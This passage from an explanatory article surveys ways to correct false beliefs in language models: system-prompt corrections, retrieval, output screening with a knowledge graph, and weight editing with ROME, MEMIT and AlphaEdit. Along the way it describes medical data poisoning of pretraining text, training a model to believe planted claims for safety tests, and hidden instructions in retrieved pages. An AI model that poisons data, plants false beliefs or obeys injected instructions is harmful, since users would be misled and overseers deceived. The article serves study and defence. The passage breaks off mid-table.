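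A single document has even less effect. Researchers measure how far a model has memorized an example by comparing its probability of giving the example's answer with that of a model trained without the example. For one bad recipe among a thousand, the difference is close to zero, and the correct way to untrain it is to leave the model unchanged. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) compare this to a Lego castle built with identical bricks borrowed from two friends. If one friend wants a brick back, the builder could return a spare from the other friend and leave the castle standing. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot use the finished weights to prove that someone's data was removed, because different data can lead to the same weights. An unchanged model might be acceptable to the recipe's owner,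 but it would not satisfy the baker who complained.

The baker wants the result of unlearning, a model that matches one trained on none of the thousand documents. But a hundred examples don't fully determine which pattern to remove. If all of them came from one badly scanned cookbook, the repair procedure might remove the false temperature or the cookbook's whole style of recipe. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods built for untraining failed badly when researchers had identified only part of the corrupted data. If the developer finds all thousand documents, untraining and unlearning have the same goal.

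Adding doubtful pages to the list to be safe can also harm the model. *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that an incomplete forget set leaves memorized material behind, while training a model to forget material it never learned removes almost nothing and damages its other abilities. It may also be unclear which pages belong in the full set. A maintenance guide that never mentions cakes might still contain an estimate of oven life based on a bakery running at 450°F.

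### Where the definitions give awkward answers

A model can still be wrong after successful undoing if the reference model would have guessed the same falsehood. Suppose an attacker plants the claim that a drug's dose is 500 mg, when the right dose is 50 mg but most related drugs use 500 mg. The reference model, trained without the attacker's pages, might well infer 500 mg from the related drugs. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports a measured case of such guessing.

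The researchers used questions about invented authors, and a reference model that had never trained on the target authors still gave the target information in 23.75% of its answers to direct questions. It could guess, for example, that a novelist from Baku drew on the city's rich history. The model that had trained on those authors scored 98.25%, and four suppression methods scored between 0% and 8.5%, well below the reference model. For the drug, the developer has to teach the right dose, not just match the reference model.

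The reference model may also have no answer. If every document about a rare drug gave the false dose, removing them all might leave a model that gives "50 mg" a probability of 0.04 and "500 mg" 0.05. Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may then invent something plausible, because removing data was never meant to guarantee true answers. Replacing a false belief with a true one needs a different standard in such cases. For model editing, Triantafillou and colleagues suggest using the model that would have resulted from training on the right facts from the start. For the rare drug, that means correcting the dose in each false document instead of deleting the document.

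Correcting documents also suits a belief that is partly right. "Preheat the oven to 450°F before baking a cake" is right about preheating but wrong about the temperature. Deleting every document that contains the sentence would also remove what those documents taught about preheating, and a repair that faithfully undid the training on them would have to reproduce that loss. The developer should first decide which part of the belief to change, and test that the model still recommends 450°F for pizza.

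Disputed claims are the hardest case because the operator may be wrong. For example, a clinic might change the dose a model recommends to match an old guideline when the model had learned the new one. The model's resistance to the change doesn't show who is right because, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out, an update that contradicts what a model has learned looks false when checked against that learning, whether or not the update is true.

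They also compared two ways of producing the training answers. They either told the model simply to assert the false version or gave it a coherent description of a world in which that version was true. The second way led to less misalignment for eleven of the twelve facts, and the models generally came to believe the falsehood more deeply. An operator who is right would therefore prefer the second way, but it would do more lasting harm if the operator were wrong. Until someone settles the dispute, an override that names its source is safer, because anyone who can read the instruction can see the override and remove it.

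### Which outcome each fault calls for

If an attacker planted the falsehood, the repair should undo everything the attacker's documents taught the model, because they may have taught it more than the one claim anyone has noticed. The developer can do this without knowing the right answer, by identifying the forged documents by where they came from. If the resulting model doesn't know the answer or guesses wrongly, the developer still has to teach it the truth.

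When a false belief comes from an honest error, such as a misread cookbook, replacing it with the true one is enough. The model must use the correct temperature, 350 degrees, wherever it matters, but it doesn't need to match a model that never saw the cookbook.

Outdated facts should also be replaced rather than erased. The old documents were true when people wrote them, and a model that learns a new minister's name should still be able to say who held the post before.

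When the false claim came from a fetched page, the weights don't need repair. The operator can fix the search results or override the answer. Suppressing the answer is a reasonable stopgap for any of these faults when a wrong answer is dangerous and nobody yet knows the right one. For example, a medical chatbot that declines to give a dose is less useful than one that gives the right dose, but much safer than one that gives ten times that amount.

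## Correcting answers without changing the weights

If a recipe chatbot recommends baking cakes at 450°F, its operator can change its answers in an afternoon by adding one line to the system prompt, such as "Cakes bake at 350°F." This method, called system-prompt correction, puts the correct fact before every conversation and requires only API access.

### A sentence before every conversation

A model computes each next word from all the text before it, including the system prompt. An instruction there makes the answer depend on p(350 | instruction, question) instead of p(350 | question). In the invented cake figures above, the instruction moved the difference of log probabilities from −2.1 to 2.9, a shift of 5 units, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 150. The first 2.1 units only make the two answers equally likely. If a user's phrasing halved the effect of the instruction,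 the model would still choose 450 over 350 about two times in five.

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) contains several examples from a deployed model. The November 9 version states that Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election. The model's reliable knowledge ends in January 2025, so its training data probably contained little about the result. Another passage instructs the model to recommend a different eating-disorder helpline instead of NEDA's, which has permanently closed. A third reports that Anthropic suspended two newer models in June 2026 and restored them on July 1. It adds that the notice is the model's only source on these events, and that the model should look for newer information when it can search.

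Corrections in the prompt are quick to make and easy to withdraw. Anthropic published the new version seventeen days after the previous one, with the names of its latest models updated. If a correction is wrong, the operator can delete the line and the model will behave as it did before, which is easier than reversing any of the methods that change weights.

### Where a standing instruction fails

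The effect of a correction depends heavily on how the user words the question. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open-weight models a false statement followed by a question about it, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorized answer 24% of the time on average, and larger models did so more often. But rewording the question changed that rate by as much as 95 percentage points in one model, Qwen3-14B, between the plain question and a sentence for the model to finish that began "Of course, the capital of". An operator who tests a correction with one wording therefore learns little about how it will work with another.

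In the same experiments, replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it made all 31 models more likely to follow it. The median gain in probability was 0.19, though the gain in one model was only 0.01. A short paragraph on why cakes need 350°F and what happens at 450°F should therefore work better than the temperature alone.

Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested whether models kept to users' constraints over 50 turns, and found that accuracy declined even when there was only one constraint, given at the start. The decline was up to 12% in the simpler settings. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) attributes such losses partly to drift, in which a standing instruction loses influence, and partly to dilution, in which irrelevant history builds up around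 useful text. Its system stores standing instructions separately from the rest of the conversation. Removing that store lowered the system's score for following instructions from 8.18 to 1.95.

The model's own mistakes can make this worse. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that models rely too much on their earlier replies, so an error in one turn carries into later ones. If the correction fails once and the model writes 450, that reply becomes part of the input for the next one. Users also make the problem worse when they disagree. In the tests reported by *IHDec* (2026), models followed system instructions least well in conversations where the user had contradicted them twice.

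To counter fading in long conversations, Anthropic can attach a reminder to the end of a user's message, close to the reply. Most of the evidence for fading concerns rules about how to answer, such as beginning every reply with the letter "o". Stated facts may fade in the same way, but this is an inference.

An operator who starts with one false belief to correct may soon have many. *SEQUOR* found that models had more trouble following several constraints at once, particularly when the constraints arrived one after another instead of all together. Fouilhé and colleagues tested something closer to a list of corrections by inserting true statements about other countries' capitals between a false statement and the question. The more true statements they inserted, the less often the Pythia models, an older family with up to 12 billion weights, used the false statement. A long list of corrected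 temperatures, doses and dates might similarly make a model less likely to use each correction, although the exact figures probably would not hold for a current commercial model.

Finally, a correction in the system prompt applies only where that prompt is used. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to these prompts apply to its own apps and website but not to the API. A company building on the API has to write the correction into its own prompt, and may not know that it needs one. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights without the operator's instruction.

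### Training a model to believe its prompt

One way to strengthen a correction is to train the model once to treat any claim in a marked slot of its system prompt as true. Sutradhar and Roger tried this in November 2026. They put a claim in the slot, followed it with a document that takes the claim for granted, and trained the model to predict only the document. After training on many different claims, the model should also treat new claims in the slot as true, whereas ordinary synthetic document finetuning needs a new round of training for every claim.

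They generated 10,280 false facts in 31 subject areas. Their main model, built on the open-weight Qwen3-8B, trained on about 1,000 of them, using about 500,000 documents. They mixed in documents about true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the slot as a sign of falsehood. They also included ordinary questions with the slot empty or its contents irrelevant, so that the model would otherwise behave normally.

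In a separate series of runs, they varied the number of facts from 100 to 10,000, with 100 documents for each fact. They then tested the models on new claims, and counted an answer as belief only if the model used the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Adding more facts helped more than adding more documents per fact, which brought little improvement beyond about 100.

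The belief was weaker when a user argued against it. In the push-back test, a user asked about the claim, questioned the answer, and then told the model that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model asserted the false claim at the end of 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning the prompt, raised this to 55%. Models finetuned on that single claim held it more firmly than the model did after either stage of training.

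Some of these scores are too strict for judging a repair. A chatbot that says "my instructions give 350°F" has given a useful answer, and the user can see where it came from. Sutradhar and Roger count that as a failure because they want to fool the model in safety tests, where a model that knows it is following a prompt may act differently. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claim in up to about 90% of answers, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%. An operator correcting a recipe could accept the 90% rate.

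However, anyone able to write in the slot could plant a falsehood as easily as a correction, which would be a serious weakness in a deployed model. The researchers regard the method as a tool for research, not for deployment.

### Why the truth may hold better

The push-back test favours the user because the planted claims are false and contradict the model's other knowledge. Models also abandoned the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues put in prompts when users challenged them. A true correction reverses part of this advantage. A model told that cakes bake at 350°F has already learned details from many recipes, such as browning, moisture and baking times, that fit this temperature, and an honest user who checks an authoritative cookbook will find that it agrees with the correction. A true correction will therefore probably survive more arguments than a planted falsehood.

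Sutradhar and Roger provide indirect support by counting words such as "false" in the model's internal activity. Just after the original model read a claim in the prompt, an average of 0.534 of the ten most prominent words at each layer were of this kind if the claim was false, and 0.007 if it was true. The claims that clashed most with general knowledge also remained among the hardest to sustain under pushback.

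However, the model in their experiment had sound beliefs to begin with. In a model with an implanted belief, the correction conflicts with at least one thing the model has learned, and asking "Are you sure?" could make it return to 450. Whether the correction holds probably depends on how much related knowledge the model has on each side. That knowledge should favour the truth for cake temperatures but help much less with the dose of a rare drug. Neither study tests this directly by planting a falsehood, correcting it in the prompt and then arguing against the correction.

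### From question to passage to answer

Retrieval grounding also adds text to the prompt, but software chooses the text for each question. The operator first assembles an index, which might be a set of trusted cookbooks or much of the web, and divides it into passages. A small model, called an embedding model, converts each passage into a list of numbers (a vector) so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.

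When a user asks how hot the oven should be for a sponge, an embedding model converts the question into a vector q of the same length. The software compares q with the vector d of each passage, often by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The software ranks the passages by score and places the best few in the prompt with the question, and the language model writes an answer from them. Many products add a keyword search or a second model that reorders the results.

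The ranking measures how closely a page's subject matches the question and doesn't account for whether the page is accurate. A page recommending 450°F for sponge cake matches as well as one recommending 350°F, so the operator has to choose accurate pages for the index.

### When the passage contradicts the belief

Even with the right page in the prompt, a model may still answer from what it learned in training. How often it does so has varied widely between studies. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two experiments. In the first, from 2021, models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time when one name was swapped for another in an existing passage, leaving other details that still fitted the original name. In the later one, which used fluent passages written around the new answer, models adopted that answer about 96% of the time.

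In his own experiment, he asked five recent models 450 questions about subjects such as films and books, ranging from the obscure to the very famous. He first recorded each model's unaided answer. In one condition, he then put a single sentence with a different answer before the question. In another, the model's answer was already in the conversation, and the user introduced the sentence as a new source that disagreed.

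When the sentence came alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had already committed to an answer, Claude followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. In this second condition, the models followed the sentence less often when the subject was better known. Each additional unit on a logarithmic scale of Wikipedia page views lowered the odds by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence for 84.6% of the obscure subjects but 53.8% of the famous ones.

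A chatbot that searches before it answers will therefore usually adopt the retrieved figure. It will be harder to correct if it first says 450 from memory and searches only after the user objects, because its earlier answer is already in the text.

The instruction that accompanies the passage matters even more. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the passage, they nearly always followed it. When he told them to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time. An operator who supplies a passage to correct a known false belief should tell the model to answer only from that passage.

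In these experiments, a false sentence contradicts a true belief, whereas in a repair, a true passage contradicts a false belief. The mechanism doesn't obviously depend on which is true, and Slocum and colleagues did find that an accurate search result sharply reduced planted beliefs. But an error that the model met thousands of times in training may resist correction as a famous fact does. Facts that change over time may also be unusually hard to correct. According to Jeripity Venkata, an earlier study found that whether an answer changes over time predicted resistance to a passage better than popularity did (a correlation of −0.27, against −0.10). *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that such facts may be harder to correct because training data contain contradictory versions of them. That would be a problem for retrieval,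 since operators need it most for facts that change.

Search results that disagree create another problem, because models tend to prefer the passage that matches what they already learned, according to two earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata cites. This helps protect a model with correct beliefs from bad passages, but a model that wrongly believes the right temperature is 450°F might pick the one recipe out of five that makes the same mistake.

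### No page, a false page, an ignored page

Retrieval can't correct a false belief if the model never searches. Many products let the model decide whether to search, and a model that is confidently wrong may not do so. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes testing whether more than 200 questions about the US midterm elections, each in three variations, triggered a web search. An operator correcting a known falsehood can take this decision away from the model by making the software search whenever a question involves the subject.

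A search can also return nothing useful, and the model then answers from its weights. Anthropic's instructions to Claude Haiku 4.5 forbid this for doses of children's medicines. The model may state a dose only if the product's official label is in the conversation, whether the model found it by searching or the user supplied it. Otherwise, it must refer the person to a pharmacist or doctor. The same rule would be excessive for low-stakes questions, such as those about cakes.

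Models readily follow a single retrieved passage, which makes retrieval good at correcting false beliefs but also lets a false page in the index introduce them, as the rabies hoax in DuckDuckGo's search answers showed. Telling the model to rely only on the document makes it easier both to correct and to mislead. A retrieved page can also contain hidden instructions to the model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) describes this as often a more pressing problem than poisoned training data for medical tools that retrieve documents, and recommends checking where retrieved content comes from. A closed index of a few hundred vetted documents is much easier to defend than the open web, but someone must keep it up to date.

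An answer may also contradict the page it cites. The software can attach a link because it retrieved the page, while the model takes the number from its weights, so a reader sees "450°F" above a link to a recipe that gives 350°F. The experiments on conflict did not ask for citations, so they don't measure how often this happens, but they do show that models can keep a trained answer when a passage in their context contradicts it. A citation makes the error easier to find only if somebody opens the link. Software can catch some wrong numbers by checking that each figure in the answer also appears in the cited passage.

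### Three remedies on a poisoned medical model

Alber, Yang and colleagues (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025) tried several of these remedies on models that had learned falsehoods in pretraining. The study is unusually relevant because most work on false beliefs adds them to a finished model. The researchers replaced a small share of the text in The Pile, a widely used training dataset, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result.

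Six of the poisoned models had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% were false. Larger models, with 4 billion weights, trained on about 105 billion tokens, of which a much smaller share were false. The lowest share that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%, or about one million tokens, all of it misinformation about vaccines. Harmful content rose by 4.8% at that level, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. People judged the harm by reading what the models wrote, but the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

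The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* sets out how the researchers then tried to reduce the harm.

| Remedy | Poisoned model (4 billion weights) | What the researchers did | Significant fall in harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.001% false | Added a request to follow evidence-based medicine and avoid harm | No |
| Retrieval | 0.001% false | Added the closest match from 23.5 million PubMed abstracts | No |
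| Supervised finetuning | 0.1% false | Trained ten times over on 16,407 medical questions and answers | No |

These results are weaker evidence against the remedies than they seem. The prompt was a general request for good medicine and did not state the correct fact about any vaccine, so it was not a system-prompt correction in the sense used here. A model that treats a falsehood as sound medicine could follow the prompt and still repeat the falsehood.

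The retrieval test has a similar gap, because nothing ensured that the abstracts added to the prompts contradicted the misinformation. The prompts were fragments, such as the name of a condition followed by "risks", and the software added whichever abstract was closest in subject. It retrieved only nine different abstracts across the test. The finetuning likewise used general medical questions, and the finetuned model had received a hundred times the dose of misinformation that the other two had.

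The models were a poor match for a modern chatbot because they had only pretraining, without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or use supplied documents. Alber and colleagues warn that results may differ for models that have it. The recent models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment adopted a contradicting sentence almost every time. Finding no significant reduction also does not prove that there was none, particularly when the harm was small to begin with. The study supports the narrower conclusion that general good advice and loosely related reading are not enough. The operator has to know what the false belief is and supply text that contradicts it.

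### Checking the answer before anyone reads it

The remedy that worked in the study screened the model's output without changing the model. Alber and colleagues used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". Their graph came from BIOS, a collection that other researchers had used software to compile from the medical literature. After the team removed synonyms, the graph held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

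The check has four steps. First, GPT-4 rewrites the medical claims in the poisoned model's answer as triplets. Next, an embedding model trained on medical searches maps each concept and relation to the nearest entries in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". The software then looks for the resulting triplet in the graph and treats the claim as potentially harmful if it isn't there. Finally, the software reverses the verdict for denials. For example, "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" would match the claim that aspirin does treat it, which is missing from the graph, so the software accepts the denial as true.

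The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, a measure known as sensitivity or recall. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, was 80.3%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) ≈ 0.857

The F1 of 85.7% depends on how many of the test passages were harmful, so it doesn't show that the check is ready for use. The supplement gives an overall accuracy of 78.1%. Together with the precision and recall, that implies that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the check flagged roughly 56% of the harmless ones. If 5 in 100 answers from a medical chatbot were harmful, a check with the same error rates would catch between four and five of them, but would also flag about 53 of the 95 harmless answers. Its precision would fall from 80% to about 8%.

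Many of the false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph, since a true claim that nobody has entered looks the same as a false one. When the researchers tried a different database, UMLS, it contained only about 11% of the true, harmless relations they looked for. Even a complete graph of relations like "may treat" and "may cause" would not catch a wrong number attached to a true relation, such as a dose ten times too high.

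The approach still has advantages for a known false belief. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research was done, says the check is nearly instantaneous and works independently of the model it screens, so an API customer could use it. A check built for one error can also be far more precise than one built for all of medicine. The recipe operator needs only a table of sensible oven temperatures and a program that finds the temperature in each cake recipe. This check would miss the error in oven software or a repair budget, where 450 may appear without the word "cake" or not appear at all.

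### Stopgap and second layer

In 2026, OpenAI used a prompt as a stopgap after its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). The company traced much of this to rewards it had given while training a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it added an instruction against mentioning the creatures to Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command that lets users start Codex without the instruction, in which case the metaphors can return.

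When a deployed model holds a false belief, the operator should add a correction to the prompt at once, supply a trusted source if the subject is dangerous, and screen answers for the known error while the developer looks for its cause. The prompt should also note why each correction is there and when to review it. Otherwise, corrections accumulate until they weaken each other, or remain after the facts they state have changed.

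Some of these measures should stay after the developer has repaired the weights. Officeholders and drug guidance will change again, so retrieval remains the better source for them however good the repair is. For questions about vaccines or children's doses, a check on the output is worth some false alarms, because the repair may have missed a wording that no tester tried. The developer has to test the repaired model with the prompt, retrieval and output check switched off, because a model that still believes the 450°F figure can pass with them on.

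## Editing the weights that produce the false answer

The cake model answers from its weights alone when the correcting prompt and the search tool are switched off. Model editing directly calculates new values for a few of those weights so that the model answers 350 instead of 450. The developer needs access to the weights, a sentence that triggers the false answer, and the right answer, but doesn't need the documents the model learned the falsehood from.

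### A layer as a store of keys and values

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each word separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts. The first half of a block turns the subject, such as "Space Needle", into a list of numbers called a key. The second half is a matrix of weights, W, which multiplies the key to produce another list, the value. The value carries what the model recalls about the subject, such as that it is in Seattle.

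Their evidence came from causal tracing, which they ran on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They first ran the model normally and recorded its internal activity. They then added random noise to the numbers representing the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at a single point. Restoring the 15th layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

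Causal tracing may be a poor guide to where an edit should go. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that editing can work in different layers from those where tracing locates the fact. More recent work doesn't assume that the model stores a fact in the layer these methods edit. A developer should therefore choose the layer by trying edits in several and testing the results.

### ROME changes one key

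Meng, Bau and colleagues turned the idea into an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It looks for a new matrix Ŵ that gives the desired value for one key and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here k\* is the key for the subject, and v\* is the value the layer should return for it. The layer currently returns Wk\*, so the edit has to make up the difference, v\* − Wk\*. C summarizes the layer's keys for ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, reduces the change along the directions those keys use most. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row gives a matrix. This matrix is called "rank one" because each of its rows is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

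To find k\*, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and averages the keys. It then searches for a v\* that makes the model give the new answer. If the edit places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, a penalty discourages values that would change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.

For example, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. The key to edit is (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1, so the edit adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The new matrix, Ŵ, has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

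| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit succeeds for (1, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged because the two keys are at right angles. The third key, (0.8, 0.6), overlaps the edited one by 0.8, so it receives 0.8 of the change. This spillover helps if (1, 0) stands for "cake" and (0.8, 0.6) for "cupcake", but it damages a correct belief if (0.8, 0.6) stands for a flatbread that needs 450°F.

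To measure spillover, Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for researchers to write into models. Each comes with rephrasings, whose answers should change with the edit, and questions about neighbouring subjects, whose answers should stay the same. After single edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 99.9% of direct prompts and 99.1% of rephrasings. The right answer was still more probable for 78.9% of neighbouring subjects, compared with 83.0% before the edits. Ordinary finetuning on the same statements made the new answer more probable in every direct prompt, but the right answer remained more probable for only 10.3% of neighbouring subjects.

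These scores can overstate an edit's success, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. The half-finished cake repair would pass, with a probability of 0.48 for "350" and 0.44 for "450". CounterFact also tests the opposite of a repair, since its edits always replace a true answer with a false one.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit change many

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which calculates one change for a whole batch of facts:

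Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of all the facts to edit, and the columns of R are the differences between the desired values and those W currently returns. C₀ is the matrix C from ROME, multiplied by a factor that sets how much weight the old keys get relative to the new ones. ROME makes W return exactly the desired value for its one key, whereas MEMIT finds the best compromise between fitting the new facts and preserving the old ones. MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers, from the third to the eighth in GPT-J, so that no single layer has to change much.

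"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" also reports a test that is closer to a repair than CounterFact, because it added 10,000 correct facts to GPT-J. The facts came from zsRE, a set of questions about real people, places and works. After the edits, the right answer was the most probable one for 96.7% of the questions, up from 26.4%, and for 89.7% of rephrased questions, up from 25.8%. Accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed. When ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row, the right answer was the most probable one for 21.0% of the questions, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 0.9%.

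AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaces MEMIT's compromise with a restriction. Let K₀ hold the keys of facts to protect, which in practice come from 100,000 statements drawn at random from Wikipedia. The method finds the directions that these keys hardly use and builds a matrix P that removes every other direction from the change. Since PK₀ is then zero, or nearly so,

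(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the protected keys return the same values as before. The change that AlphaEdit finally adds to W is

R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new ones do not undo them, and the identity matrix I keeps the change small.

Protecting a key limits the directions an edit can use. If the developer in the small example wants to protect the overlapping key (0.8, 0.6), the change must lie along (0.6, −0.8), the only direction at right angles to it. Without the penalty on large changes, the edited matrix has rows (0, 1.33) and (1, −0.33). It still sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), and it returns (0.8, 0.6) unchanged. But it now sends (0, 1), which the plain edit left alone, to (1.33, −0.33). Protecting both (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) would leave no direction free and make the edit impossible. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so far more directions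 are available, though still a limited number.

### Consequences that an edit leaves behind

When a fact changes, related facts should change with it, and researchers call these further changes ripple effects. If an edit lowers the baking temperature a model gives from 450°F to 350°F, its baking times, its advice about burnt edges and its estimate of how long a bakery's ovens last should change too. They will change only if the model works them out from the temperature each time. A model that learned from documents that bakery ovens wear out quickly can keep producing that claim after the edit, because the claim is stored under its own key.

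Editing a fact can also change some of what a model says about the same subject. After ROME was used to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician and had invented the first vaccine. Meng, Bau and colleagues warn that an edited model fills gaps with such plausible inventions. Consequences further from the subject seem much harder to produce. When Slocum and colleagues planted claims with AlphaEdit, the models mostly failed to use them in other tasks.

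A model also stores each direction of a fact separately, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. An edit to the key for "cake" might correct the answer to "How hot should the oven be for a cake?", but the model might still list cake when asked "What can I bake at 450°F?"

Edits made in one language also carry over poorly to some others. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) made edits in English and tested them in four other languages. After edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B gave the new CounterFact answer a higher probability than the old one in 97.0% of English cases and 89.6% of German ones, but in only 58.7% of Hindi, 57.9% of Chinese and 54.1% of Urdu cases.

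Part of the explanation is the overlap in the small example. The Hindi name for a subject produces a different key, which receives the English change only in proportion to its overlap with the English key. For ROME, that proportion is

α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

where k₁ is the English key and k₂ the key in the other language. With C equal to the identity, the keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) give α = 0.8. In Llama, α peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu in every layer. Besides being too small, the change often pointed the wrong way, because the value that would produce the new answer in Hindi differed from the one that worked in English. Verma and colleagues trained the model to bring its keys in different languages closer together, which improved the overlap a good deal but the edits only partly, at some cost to other abilities.

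Editing the fact only in English could therefore leave a Spanish or Hindi recipe at 450°F. This matters most when the model learned the falsehood from training documents, since Slocum and colleagues found that false claims learned from English documents spread readily to other languages. The simplest precaution is to edit and test the fact in every language the product serves.

Finally, many beliefs consist of several claims, like the baking advice that Slocum and colleagues planted, which was also wrong about butter and vanilla. An editor has to break such a belief into single statements of subject, relation and answer:

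- cakes bake at 350°F, and also at 175°C
- sponges, cupcakes and fruit cakes each have their own temperature
- 450°F suits pizza but not cake
- the butter should be soft, and a teaspoon of vanilla is enough

Someone has to think of each line and make a separate edit for it. Even then, the list doesn't cover oven software, where the number may appear beside a variable name with no subject. Editing is also less certain to work for temperatures than for cities or professions, because Meng, Bau and colleagues did not investigate numerical knowledge.

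### Editing used as unlearning

Since 2025, several groups have used editing to remove knowledge by replacing the model's answer with a refusal, a meaningless word or silence. As a repair, this counts as suppression. A developer who knows the correct answer would write it in instead, but the experiments are still useful because they measure how much of the old answer remains after an edit.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, tried to remove 40 real-world facts from Llama2-7B. They scored each reply by how much of the original answer's wording it contained. Using the editing method AlphaEdit to replace the answers with refusals lowered the model's score from 0.82 to 0.08. It scored 0.14 on rephrased versions of the questions, and still scored 0.69 on questions it was supposed to keep answering. None of the other methods they tested, including four standard unlearning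 methods that retrain the model, did as well on all three measures together.

The result was much worse for facts the model had learned in finetuning. The researchers trained the same model on invented contracts until it answered perfectly, then used AlphaEdit to remove 20 of the answers. The score on those fell to 0.05, but the score on the other contract questions also fell, from about 1.0 to 0.25. Editing may therefore be less precise for a company correcting a falsehood from its own finetuning than for the developer of the original model.

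ROME and MEMIT badly damaged the model at this scale, leaving it with scores of 0.04 and 0.01 on the real-world facts it should have kept. Li and colleagues made both methods usable by joining the questions in groups of five and giving each group a single refusal, which reduced 80 edits to 16. This works only when the questions in a group share an answer. A correction could group five wordings of the cake question, which all have the answer 350, but not questions about five drugs with different doses.

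In a larger test, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026, *ZeroUnlearn*) removed 1,000 CounterFact facts from Llama-3.2-3B by training the edits to produce the marker that ends a reply. Their own method also penalizes any resemblance between the new value and the old one. Before editing, the model gave the original answers an average probability of 22.1%.

| Method | Original wording | Rephrased | Accuracy on neighbouring facts |
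|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| ROME | 21.9% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
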